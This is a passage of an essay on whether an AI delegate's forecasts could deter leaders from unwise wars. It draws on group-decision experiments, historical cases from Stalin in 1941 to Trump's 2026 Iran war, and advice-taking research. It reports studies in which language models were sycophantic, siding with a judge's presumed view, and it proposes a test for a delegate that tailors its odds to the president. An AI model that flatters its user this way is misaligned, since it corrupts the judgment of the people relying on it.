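The AI produced this big improvement without any inside knowledge. But no condition used the devil's advocate alone, so its contribution is unknown. Many more people encountered the advocate in one AI condition than in the other, yet the two conditions did equally well, which weakly suggests that it wasn't the main cause. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI as without it. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups that would otherwise have split. The devil's advocate is an unlikely explanation for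 that part of the gain, because the technique is meant to break up agreement.

Groups that received public messages brought out more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without AI. A war council could use that kind of help if, say, the navy knew of a problem that the air force didn't. But according to Córdova and colleagues, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with 1,475 people in groups of five, found that groups shared more information without reliably becoming more accurate.

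None of these groups had a boss. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups that were more like a cabinet. They assigned 96 people to groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. In one version, an AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. The atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send the AI a private objection, which the AI rephrased and posted as its own. Juniors then took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied.

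Lee and colleagues had expected the private channel to make juniors feel safer, because nobody could tell their objections from the AI's. If a president used such a channel, an aide who knew that the war plan wouldn't work could pass a warning through the AI delegate without risking a career, but the president would take it for another AI-generated objection.

### Does the AI mean it?

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their AI critics were prompted to object, as was the one in the 2026 hiring experiment. An AI with that instruction is a devil's advocate, and if people react to it as they did to Nemeth's human advocates, the president will discount its objections.

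de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, doubt that an AI could be anything else. Language models have no real beliefs, goals or social stakes, they argue, so their objections feel artificial in a live debate. They would rather have people use a model beforehand, to sharpen their own arguments and rehearse against likely criticism. That could have helped someone like Ball. It would help the advocates of war just as much, though, and a president who rehearsed with it might arrive with an answer to every objection and no more doubt than before.

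Whether a model's objection depends on its forecast matters more here than whether the model has beliefs in the full human sense. Suppose a president favours 100 plans, of which 50 are bad. A devil's advocate objects to all of them, while a delegate objects only when it predicts that a plan is bad. The delegate is right about 80% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones.

| Critic | Plans it objects to | Share of those that are bad | Plans it lets pass | Share of those that are bad |
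|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | 100 | 50% | 0 | – |
| Delegate with its own forecast | 50 | 80% | 50 | 20% |

The devil's advocate may make good arguments, but the president learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects. When the delegate objects, the president should raise his estimate of the probability that the plan is bad from 50% to 80%, even before hearing any reasons. Readers of the Israeli unit's papers could not draw that kind of inference from its objections.

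The delegate can also embolden the president, because he learns something when it doesn't object. Ten of the 50 plans it lets pass are bad, and he will pursue those with more confidence than if he had never asked. If he is holding back because he underrates his chances, a faithful delegate, which must object whenever its forecast differs from his, will argue for war. A devil's advocate against attacking would never do that.

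The delegate will also have no disagreement to voice if the president got his estimate from it. He would then need a second system to question the first, like the one critic that helped in the 2024 experiment. That critic didn't reliably stop groups from following wrong predictions about the kind of defendant missing from the AI's training data, and a new war may be just as unfamiliar to both of the president's systems.

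An AI's objections are only this useful if they come from its forecast and not from a guess about what the president wants to hear. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded which side four models took on 145 mostly moral questions, using only questions where rewording didn't change the answer. They then told each model about a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view, and let it choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side. This is a form of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. However, the models had been told to persuade, which gave them a reason to pick the easier case.

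The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it rated the ones against the arguing model's own position as better, especially for clarity and relevance. Both judges were AI systems, so people may react differently. If the result holds for people, a president can't tell from the quality of an argument whether his delegate believes it, so he should also ask the delegate for a probability.

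Newer models also differ in whose opinion their advice follows. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) makes a model pick a side on questions with no correct answer, then measures how far its advice moves with the user's stated position and how far with its own. Results varied widely between models from different companies. A delegate that mostly follows the user will hardly ever object, but if it mostly follows its own opinion, it will object, perhaps because it values the disputed province differently from the president. The president needs a delegate that holds to its own view of the odds of winning and defers to him on what winning is worth.

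He could check for this by asking for the odds in two separate conversations, once as someone who favours the attack and once as someone who opposes it. If the delegate gives a 50% chance both times, its objection doesn't depend on his view, but if it gives 65% when he favours the attack and 40% when he opposes it, it is adjusting its answer to suit him. He should then give it new evidence and see whether the figure changes, since Nemeth argued that no argument can change the position of someone playing a role.

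He would also do better not to make the AI delegate his official critic. If everyone knows its job is to object, they may treat even its sincere warnings as Ball's colleagues treated his. He can ask it for a forecast every time and, separately, for the best case against the plan, labeled as an exercise. An honest delegate would label it that way anyway, because it can't pretend to believe an argument it makes on request.

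## What became of accurate warnings before past wars?

How leaders responded to accurate warnings before past wars bears on the last two premises of the counter-case, that a leader believes a correction and then acts on it. The most famous warnings were about an imminent enemy attack.

Joseph Stalin received dozens of accurate warnings in the first half of 1941. Soviet agents in Berlin and Tokyo reported that Germany was preparing to invade the Soviet Union, and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, also sent a warning. Stalin thought Hitler would finish his war with Britain first, and he suspected the British of trying to draw him into it. Some reports also gave dates in May that passed without an attack. On 17 June, five days before Germany invaded, Stalin's head of state security forwarded him a message in which an agent in German air force headquarters reported that preparations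 were complete. Stalin scrawled an obscenity on it and called the agent a source of disinformation.

In Israel in 1973, the analysts themselves made the main mistake. Military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were ready for war, but the analysts kept to their view. Late on 5 October an Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, that the attack would come the next day. Meir believed this warning and called up the reserves only hours before the attack. She rejected her chief of staff's proposal to strike first.

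The counter-case depends on leaders heeding a different kind of warning, that their own plan will go badly. Leaders who believe an enemy is about to attack can become more aggressive, as Meir might have if she had listened to her chief of staff. To heed a warning about their own plan, leaders have to give up something they want. They know more about that plan than Stalin knew about Hitler's, so they have less excuse for misjudging it, but they also have more reason to hope the warning is wrong.

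The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that leaders make most of the crucial mistakes in famous intelligence failures, while professional analysts make them occasionally and the people who collect information seldom do. Evidence in a crisis is usually ambiguous, and busy leaders tend to interpret it to fit what they already believe. Betts doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would cure this. For example, analysts who are quicker to raise the alarm will also raise more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore the warnings. If he is right, an AI that only improves the analysis would address the smaller part of the problem.

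### Iraq, 2003

Two months before the United States invaded Iraq, the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of the American intelligence agencies, completed two papers on what would follow. *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003) covered Iraq, and the other paper covered the wider region. President George W. Bush hadn't asked for either. According to Common Dreams (2007), both began as an initiative of the State Department's policy planning office, then led by Richard Haass.

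The analysts expected that building a democracy would be long, difficult and probably turbulent. They saw "a significant chance" that Iraqi groups would fight each other unless an occupying force prevented it, and they expected people to settle scores with members of the old regime. They thought Iraqis would judge foreign troops by whether they brought security and handed over power, and would widely reject an indefinite occupation. *Report Comes Out On "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007), a summary from the Senate's Democratic Caucus, includes further extracts in which the analysts warned that al-Qaeda would probably try hit-and-run attacks on American personnel, that some Iranian officials might work against the United States inside Iraq, and that remnants of the regime could wage guerrilla war.

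Much of this happened, but some of the forecasts were wrong. The analysts thought the worldwide terrorist threat would rise and then decline within three to five years of the invasion, but it had not declined by 2007. They listed the weakness of political Islam in Iraq as an advantage for democracy, yet religious Shia parties won the elections of 2005. They also wrote that Iraq could raise its oil production from 2.4 to 3.1 million barrels a day within three months if the war spared its oil facilities and Iraqis agreed on how to run the industry. Production took most of a decade to reach that level.

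These papers weren't written to stop a war and could not have done much to stop one, since Bush could have believed everything in them and still invaded. They made no projections about the fighting or an occupying force's policies. They described what any government would face after Saddam Hussein, whoever removed him, and gave few probabilities and no estimate of how many people would die. By Kaplan and Garrick's definition of a risk assessment, they covered what could happen but were vague about how likely it was and left out most of the consequences.

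It isn't clear that Bush read the two papers. In 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee published them with its own report, including an 81-page list of recipients. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*, the list included Stephen Hadley, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, and other officials who saw the president daily. It doesn't show who read the papers. While their deputies were receiving these warnings, Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld were speculating in public that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators.

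The committee approved its report by ten votes to five, with two Republicans joining the Democrats. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Rockefeller Unveils Phase II Report* (2007), its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, accused the administration of refusing to heed the warnings and, worse, failing to plan for them. The report itself was more cautious. In comments quoted in The Nation's *Dems Wimp Out on Bush & Prewar Intelligence*, Dianne Feinstein, another Democrat, complained that the report should have concluded that the assessments were generally good and that policymakers had done nothing with them.

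Republicans replied that the report exaggerated the agencies' foresight. The senior Republican on the committee, Christopher Bond, said it highlighted only what seemed important in retrospect. According to Truthdig's *Senators Shame Bush Over Prewar Intelligence*, which quotes The New York Times, Republicans also pointed out that the papers barely mentioned a Sunni insurgency, and that the Democratic majority had voted to leave this criticism out of the report. They had a point, because the analysts mentioned guerrilla war by members of the old regime only as one possibility in a long document, and a reader in January 2003 couldn't have known to pick out that sentence.

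The day before the report came out, Bush replied that he had received many warnings, only some of which came true, and had "weighed the risks and rewards". If so, he believed the warnings and chose war anyway, and the counter-case failed at its fifth premise. But a leader who expects a violent occupation normally prepares for one. The New Republic's *Intelligence Failure* describes a later report in which the committee found that the administration hadn't taken account of advice from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that Iraq would need a large American force for a long time. This suggests that Bush and his senior officials either didn't believe the warnings or never gave them much attention, which would mean the counter-case failed at its fourth premise.

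The same agencies had told Bush, wrongly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A better forecaster might have done more good by correcting that assessment than by improving the one about the aftermath, because the weapons assessment supplied the main public argument for the war. Bush said in 2004 that he would have invaded even if he had known the truth, but this is hard to take at face value because he was seeking re-election and defending a war he had already started. Even if he had still wanted to invade, an accurate assessment might have made it much harder for him to win support from Congress and the public.

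### January 2026: Trump holds off

President Donald Trump came close to attacking Iran in January 2026 but held off, then went to war with it in February. Because the adversary and most of his advisers were the same, these decisions are easier to compare than two wars under different presidents, though there are only two of them.

In January the Iranian government was violently suppressing the largest protests in the Islamic Republic's history. On Tuesday 13 January Trump promised the protesters that help was on its way, and by the next morning most of Washington expected air strikes. That afternoon, aides at the Pentagon learned that they could go home as normal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of U.S. military power*, a Washington Post article based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, gives several reasons:

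- **American forces weren't in place.** Trump had sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to the Caribbean, and Pentagon officials worried about fending off a major Iranian counterstrike without them.
- **Allies asked him not to attack.** Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and others feared the consequences for their region. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Israel wasn't ready to defend itself.
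- **No decisive result was in prospect.** Trump concluded that strikes wouldn't bring down the government and would do more harm than good. He worried about economic damage, a wider war and the safety of American troops in the region.
- **Iran made a concession.** Trump heard that it had cancelled the planned executions of 800 people. A conciliatory text from its foreign minister also helped.

Vice President JD Vance supported strikes because Trump had to enforce his warning to Iran not to kill protesters, while Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, urged caution. A person close to the administration described the outcome as "a cost-benefit analysis". If the counter-case is right, a leader given an accurate assessment would decide in roughly this way.

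However, several of these reasons were temporary. More ships could solve the first, and Netanyahu was asking only for a delay. A second carrier group was already on its way from the South China Sea, and officials expected Trump to have another chance to approve strikes within two or three weeks. The warnings persuaded him that he wasn't ready to attack, so he prepared. Outsiders can't tell whether the lasting objection, that strikes wouldn't achieve much, would have stopped him if the ships had been there.

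### February 2026: Trump attacks

By mid-February the ships had arrived. Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues report in *All the President's men*, a New York Times reconstruction from the first days of the war, that the Pentagon had assembled enough force for a campaign of several weeks. Israel had had time to prepare its defences, and Netanyahu was now pressing for a joint attack. Iran had crushed the protests, and the dispute was now over its nuclear programme, which it was negotiating with the United States. Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, and after a last round of talks on 26 February Trump's negotiators told him they didn't think a deal was possible.

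The events commonly said to have made Trump overconfident can't by themselves explain why he attacked Iran in February after holding off on 14 January. By that date, American forces had already captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with few losses, and Iran had already responded weakly to the American bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025. Trump's confidence may have mattered more once the military obstacles were gone.

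Trump also had a new forecast to believe, because Netanyahu came to the White House on 11 February and predicted a quick success. The Times of Israel's *Top Trump aides told him PM's prewar regime change forecast was 'farcical'* summarises a New York Times account of that meeting and the ones that followed. In August The Wall Street Journal reported a private warning from Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. According to Ynet's summary of the report, Trump had called her to the Oval Office days before the war and asked whether a full-scale attack was the right move.

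| | Netanyahu's forecast | American officials' warnings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz | Iran would be too weak to block it | Gabbard: Iran would probably move to close it. General Dan Caine: securing it would be enormously difficult | Iran closed it to its adversaries |
| Retaliation | Iran probably couldn't hit American assets in neighbouring countries | Gabbard: Iran would strike American forces and allies across the region | Iran attacked all six Gulf Arab states on the first day |
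| Iran's government | Ripe for collapse | CIA director John Ratcliffe: the idea was "farcical". Gabbard: a successor might be more hard-line | The supreme leader's son succeeded him, and the government survived |

Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Trump's senior military adviser, told Trump that the Israelis tended to oversell their plans. He also warned that a large campaign might kill many Americans and would drastically deplete American weapons stocks. He saw no quick way to replace those weapons. Trump dismissed the danger to the Strait of Hormuz because he expected the Iranian government to give in first.

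But Caine didn't tell Trump what he thought of the war as a whole. The New York Times reports that he saw his job as presenting options, though colleagues believed he considered the war a bad idea. According to Ynet, he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told Trump several times that they would manage whatever problems came up. A president could easily take that as reassurance. An AI delegate that listed the dangers and then promised to deal with each one might have the same effect.

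The CIA made its own warning easy to discount. Mazzetti and colleagues report that it gave the administration several scenarios for what might follow the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but did not say with confidence which was most likely. In one, a hard-line cleric took over, perhaps one more determined to get a nuclear weapon. In another, Iranians rose against the government, which many intelligence officials thought unlikely. In the third, a more pragmatic group of officers from the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, took control and might even give up the nuclear programme. Several senior officials seized on the third scenario. A delegate that gave even a rough probability for each scenario would at least have made this harder.

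On 26 February, Trump held what the Times calls his final meeting, without Gabbard. Vance told him attacking Iran was a bad idea but promised his support. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said they shouldn't attack if the goal was to change the regime, but that they could destroy Iran's missile programme. Trump said, "I think we need to do it," and gave the order the next day.

Accurate intelligence then helped start the war. The CIA learned that Khamenei would be at his compound in Tehran on the morning of Saturday 28 February, while senior officials met there, and the two governments chose that moment to strike. Iranian leaders had thought a daylight attack unlikely and hadn't moved to their bunkers. The CIA's director had called the hoped-for uprising farcical, but the agency's intelligence gave Trump a much better chance of killing Iran's leader. The same problem would probably arise with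 an AI delegate, because a president could ignore its forecast of the aftermath and still use its help to find the target.

Trump may also have believed he couldn't avoid the war. He told Tucker Carlson, a right-wing broadcaster who was urging him not to attack, that he had to join a strike Israel was going to launch anyway. Rubio told congressional leaders that Iran would hit American bases whichever country struck first. If they were right, some of the harm Gabbard described would have happened even if Trump had stayed out. But Netanyahu had asked for Trump's approval in December before striking Iran's missile sites, which suggests Trump could have refused it.

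### How good is the evidence about what Trump heard?

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, and officials who talk to reporters after a war has gone badly have a reason to remember warning against it. Trump denied at the time that Caine was against the war, writing on Truth Social that Caine thought any military action against Iran would be "something easily won". According to Mazzetti and colleagues, Caine had told him only days earlier that it could get many Americans killed.

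The earliest reports are the most reliable on this point, because their sources didn't yet know how the war would turn out. When the war began, officials told Reuters that Trump had heard blunt assessments of the risk of major American casualties, and that briefers had described Iranian missile attacks that might overwhelm the defences of American bases (carried by The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Within the first week, Mazzetti and colleagues published the CIA's scenarios and Caine's concerns about casualties and munitions. The account of Gabbard's warning is weaker evidence, because it appeared only after six months of war, when she had already left office.

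Accounts also differ on how strong the warnings were. In Ynet's retelling of the Journal's report, senior military leaders "cautioned" Trump about casualties and stockpiles, but in The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, which retells the same report, senior security officials "advised against" attacking. Vance's position is even less clear. Reporters describe him as favouring strikes in January, arguing in February that any attack should be big and fast, pressing for more negotiation, and finally calling the war a bad idea.

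### The warnings after nine months of war

Trump had said the war would end within six weeks. It was still going on in early December 2026, although less intensely than at first. The two countries signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes in late November.

The warning about the Strait of Hormuz was the most accurate. When Iran closed it, about a fifth of the world's trade in oil and gas came to a halt. On 3 December International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that Iran had recently disabled several ships. The next day Iran's top security official said that the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. American forces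 were blockading Iranian ports. The closure was far from complete, because they had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Persian Gulf, but they hadn't reopened the strait to normal traffic.

Caine was right about munitions. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that the United States had used $22.3 billion worth by 30 June (Al-Monitor, *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall*, 2026). The inspector general also confirmed "strategic inventory shortfalls", although Trump had insisted that stocks were full. Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, found in November that some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

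American casualties were serious, but perhaps lower than Trump's briefers had feared. By late August the war had killed 18 American service members in combat-related operations, wounded 756, and killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians. Officials had warned of "major" or "significant" losses without giving a number, so we cannot tell whether they were right.

It is also too early to judge all of Gabbard's warning about Khamenei's successor. His son Mojtaba took over and the Revolutionary Guards remained in control, which fits the first part of her warning. But in July The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks* reported that nobody had seen Mojtaba in public since the attack that killed his father, and that experts questioned how much power he had. It is still unclear whether the new leadership is more determined to build a nuclear weapon.

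American analysts also overestimated some threats and underestimated others. Ewers and Tabatabai (2026) write in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* that experts had expected Iran's allied militias, such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, to do much more damage than they did. Experts had also expected Iran to spare Gulf countries it saw as uninvolved, especially Oman, and to close the strait only as a last resort because it needed to export its own oil. Instead, Iran let its own cargoes through, blocked its adversaries' ships and charged some others a toll.

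Even so, American planning for a conflict with Iran had always included the main escalation path, the closure of the strait, as Ewers and Tabatabai note. An AI that excelled at finding overlooked dangers would have added little here, because Trump had already heard this warning and didn't believe it. An AI might even have encouraged him about how long the war would last, since the models that Li and colleagues tested were too optimistic at first.

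### Why didn't the warnings stop him?

Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* gives the harshest account of Trump's decision. It describes the failure as "permission capture", in which rigorous, relevant and available intelligence can lose out because the president prefers voices that allow him to act. These may include a foreign leader, a political loyalist or an adviser who has learned that contradicting him has consequences. Unlike ordinary groupthink, permission capture doesn't require all the advisers to agree. Once Trump's preference was clear, he needed only enough support to make dissent look timid. The article draws on Betts's argument that the breakdown often comes after the analysis, when a leader chooses which warnings matter.

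If this is right, a faithful delegate could be accurate, well informed and present at every meeting without changing anything, because Trump would need only one other person or machine to tell him that the plan would work. The delegate's greater accuracy wouldn't help, because in February Trump had good reason to trust his own officials over Netanyahu, a foreign leader who wanted his help, and he still preferred Netanyahu's forecast.

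A more forgiving reading is that Trump took a defensible gamble on divided advice. Reuters reported that his briefers described the operation as high-risk and high-reward, and as perhaps a once-in-a-generation chance to change the Middle East in America's favour. Vance and Caine had doubts but didn't try hard to stop him, and the CIA's scenarios included a good outcome. A reasonable gamble can fail, so the events since February don't show that the decision was wrong when Trump made it.

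Just Security rejects this reading because most senior officials had flatly dismissed the idea that force could change the regime. That is a strong reply if regime change was the goal, but the Times reports that Trump cared most about killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's military, and that Rubio had told him destroying the missile programme was achievable. The officials' rejection of Netanyahu's most ambitious claim therefore didn't settle whether a more limited war was worthwhile.

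The forgiving reading fits the warnings about the war's dangers less well. The warnings about Hormuz and munitions applied to a limited war too, and Trump doesn't seem to have weighed the closure of the strait against what he hoped to gain, because he assumed it wouldn't happen. He may have knowingly risked casualties, since he told the public as the war began that American lives might be lost. He apparently believed that warning and accepted the risk, so different premises of the counter-case failed for different dangers.

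RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* finds further evidence in the administration's preparations that it didn't believe the warnings. A government that expected heavy retaliation against the Gulf states would probably have moved more air defences there first, and one that expected trouble in the strait might have attacked the Revolutionary Guards' small boats before the regular navy's larger ships. This is the same kind of inference as the one about Bush and the occupation of Iraq, but it is weaker here because the Pentagon was short of air defences and couldn't have protected everyone.

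Michael Rubin, a former Pentagon official, blames the intelligence agencies instead. Ten days into the war, he wrote in the Middle East Forum's *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran* that they had expected Iran to retaliate against Israel but not to send missiles and drones at countries from Cyprus to Azerbaijan to Oman. He also accused the National Intelligence Council of encouraging groupthink and playing politics. Someone had just leaked its assessment that the war wouldn't change the regime, and Rubin thought the leak would encourage Iran to hold out.

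Ewers and Tabatabai partly support Rubin, agreeing that nobody expected such fast and intense attacks on the Gulf states. Yet Gabbard reportedly did warn of strikes on allies across the region, and when Trump said the attacks had surprised everyone, officials leaked intelligence that contradicted him. More importantly, Rubin's criticism doesn't help the case for the war. If the agencies underestimated Iran's retaliation, a more accurate assessment would have made attacking look worse. Rubin's charge of political bias would matter more to a president deciding whom to trust, because it gives the president a reason to ignore even an accurate warning.

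### The wars that didn't happen

Accurate warnings about war plans come to light almost only when leaders ignore them, so Iraq and Iran are weak evidence that leaders usually do. When a leader heeds a warning about his own plan, there is no war, and usually no Senate inquiry or newspaper investigation. If 40 leaders planned unwise wars, all received accurate warnings, and 30 called off their plans, historians would have ten wars to study, each preceded by an ignored warning. They might conclude that leaders never listen, even though three-quarters did.

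People also lose interest in warnings that turn out to be wrong. Before the 1991 Gulf War, many experts predicted thousands of American deaths. Fewer than 150 Americans died in battle, and there was no inquiry into why President George H. W. Bush had gone to war despite the warnings. Looking only at disasters therefore makes the people who gave warnings seem more accurate than they were, and the leaders who ignored them seem more foolish.

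Leaders also learn from a biased sample. When Carlson asked Trump how he could be sure that things would be all right, Trump answered, "Because it always is." He had ordered the killing of an Iranian general, Qasem Soleimani, in 2020 and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and neither led to the large war that many people had feared. But suppose an adviser correctly gives each of three operations a 20% chance of disaster. A president who orders all three has a 51% chance of seeing no disaster (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If none happens, the president may well decide that the adviser is an alarmist, and an accurate AI would face the same difficulty.

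Reporters investigated the war that Trump held back from in January 2026, but only because it had come within hours of starting. He held back again in late July. According to Ynet, he ordered an assault that he said would be larger than any military operation since the Second World War, then called it off after leaders in the region urged him not to escalate. Many other plans are probably dropped much earlier, when an adviser points out a problem and the leader loses interest, and these leave hardly any record.

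The warning about the Strait of Hormuz may have helped prevent war for decades. Ewers and Tabatabai write that earlier presidents of both parties had considered using force to weaken Iran, and planners had long expected it to close the strait in a conflict. None of those presidents started a war like the one in 2026. Their reasons surely varied, and Iran was stronger in some of those years, so this doesn't prove that the warning restrained them. But a fair assessment of whether leaders ignore the warning would count any earlier times it helped keep the peace, as well as February 2026.

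A fairer test would take every occasion when a leader seriously considered attacking, including Cold War crises that ended without fighting, and compare the advisers' predictions with what the leader did. That would require predictions recorded before the decision. Just Security proposes something close to this, a regular report to Congress on what the intelligence agencies had assessed before the president used force, including any dissent and gaps in their knowledge. Such reports would have covered February 2026, when Trump used force, but not January, when he held off.

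## When do leaders take advice they dislike?

Psychologists can study unwelcome advice without waiting for wars. They give many people the same advice and measure how far each of them moves. The usual result is advice discounting, meaning that people give another's judgment less weight than its accuracy deserves. The standard measure is the share of the distance towards the advice that someone travels:

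weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it completely scores 1. Two equally well-informed people usually do best to average their estimates, which scores 0.5.

The president in the first example thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, and he attacks if he thinks the chance is above 55%. His delegate puts it at 50%. To stay at peace, he has to move at least 15 of the 20 points towards the delegate's figure, which means giving it a weight of at least 0.75. If he takes the warning seriously enough to move halfway, he ends up at 60% and still attacks.

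### What feeling powerful does

In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) tested whether power makes people discount advice more. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Finally, they saw the correct answers, rounded to the nearest dollar and presented as another person's estimates, and could revise their own.

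People who had recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking it and 0.26 for those who had written about meals. They were also more confident in their first estimates, although these were no more accurate than anyone else's, and that confidence partly explained why they gave the advice less weight.

The president would attack either way, because a weight of 0.19 takes him from 70% to 66% and a weight of 0.28 takes him to 64%. The discounting that everybody does is a bigger obstacle to the counter-case than the extra discounting that comes with power. Averages can mislead, though, because earlier research found that people tend to ignore advice, move halfway towards it or adopt it outright. If leaders do the same, a warning could still stop a few wars even if most of them ignored it.

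In another experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities, with advice from real students who were sometimes wrong. The students who had recalled having power again gave the advice less weight, 0.19 against 0.25. Their final estimates were off by an average of $10,015, compared with $8,748 for the others, but a gap that large would appear about one time in 12 even if power had no effect. The evidence was clearer that the first group used the advice poorly. Their errors were $1,542 larger than if they had averaged their own estimates with the advice each time, compared with $498 for the other group.

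Both groups became more confident after seeing the advice. See and colleagues suggest that the powerful may have gained confidence from standing firm. If presidents react this way, rejecting a warning could leave them surer of their plans than before. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no control group that went without advice.

The workplace evidence is weaker. See and colleagues asked 208 people who were about to start business school how much power they had in their jobs. About four coworkers of each person then rated how open that person was to others' input. The simple correlation between power and openness was −0.09, too small to distinguish from chance. The link became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender, time spent working together and whether coworkers considered the person a good leader.

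### Competing with the expert

A president's advisers usually know more about their subjects than he does. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, argue that this expertise can make powerful people less willing to listen, because they see an expert as a rival. They asked participants to guess people's weights from photographs, then showed them guesses from an adviser who had scored either in the top 5% or at the average in an earlier session. In one experiment, 199 students recalled having power, lacking it or neither. In another, 202 adults all recalled having power, and half expected to cooperate with the adviser on a later task while half expected to compete.

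| Participants | Ignored an expert's advice | Ignored an average performer's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled lacking power | 7% of the time | 31% |
| Recalled having power | 56% | 53% |
| Recalled having power and expected to compete | 39% | 37% |
| Recalled having power and expected to cooperate | 15% | 36% |

People who felt powerful gave experts' advice no more weight than average performers' advice, unless they expected to cooperate with the adviser. Those who expected to cooperate with an expert were also less confident in their own guesses. A faithful delegate shares the president's aims, so the president has little reason to see it as a rival. But he might start to if it kept showing him up in front of his cabinet.

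The evidence that competitive feelings cause the discounting is less direct than it appears in the table. In the first of these experiments, participants who felt powerful and had an expert adviser scored 5.7 out of 7 for competitiveness, against 4.3 for those who felt powerless. But these scores came from questions about whether they would enjoy competing and keeping score in general, which they answered after seeing the advice.

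The effects are also surprisingly large. In a task with jars of coins, much like the one See and colleagues used, Tost and colleagues found that people who felt powerful gave advice a weight of 0.14, while people who felt powerless gave it 0.63. Participants were paid for accurate answers, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier results. Harvard later found that Gino, one of Tost's coauthors, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. That doesn't show anything wrong with this paper, but it is a reason to rely more on See's smaller estimates until someone repeats the experiments. Even a weight of 0.63 would leave the president at 57%, just above the point at which he attacks.

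### Do advisers move presidents?

Participants in these experiments had only recalled a time when they had power. A president holds real power for years, which might make him discount advice far more than they did. But he also faces many questions on which he has no opinion, whereas every participant had written down an answer before receiving advice. The advice was only a number, with no reasons attached, and little depended on getting the answer right.

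Records of real meetings suggest that presidents listen more than the experiments imply. Political scientists have assembled records of 2,685 meetings at which American presidents discussed foreign policy with their advisers between 1947 and 1988. In a sample of these meetings, presidents asked others for information or views in about a third of their contributions, and participants disagreed in 64% of the sampled meetings.

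To find out whether the advice mattered, the researchers estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was, meaning how ready to rely on force. Most of the participants had died and couldn't be surveyed, so the researchers used their biographies. Cold War surveys of the American foreign policy elite had shown which views tended to go with which backgrounds, such as party, military service and education, so they could estimate a person's hawkishness without looking at what that person recommended in the meetings.

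The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force. Moving from the least hawkish set of advisers to the most hawkish, with advisers weighted by how much they spoke, more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, though eight presidents are too few to be sure of that.

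A president who already wants to confront an enemy may invite hawks to the meeting or let them talk for longer. The researchers controlled for each meeting's topic and for differences between administrations. They found similar results during crises, and when they looked only at the senior officials whom a president can't easily leave out. The president's choice of advisers therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But the comparison is between extremes, so replacing one adviser would change much less.

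This finding supports the premise that leaders listen to advisers, but it doesn't show that they listen to the ones who are right. The researchers measured advisers' outlook, not their accuracy, and a hawk with a bad forecast may be as persuasive as a dove with a good one. They also couldn't tell whether advisers changed presidents' minds or supplied a view when a president had none.

That uncertainty may explain why the meetings and the experiments seem to have had different results. See and colleagues suggest that power might matter less if the advice came before people had formed their own judgment, although they didn't test this. If they are right, the president is much more likely to heed a delegate that helps him think about the disputed province from the beginning than one he consults about a finished war plan. But he also has to keep including it in the discussions. When Vice President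 Hubert Humphrey opposed escalating the Vietnam War in 1965, Lyndon Johnson shut him out of the discussions.

### When generals advise against war

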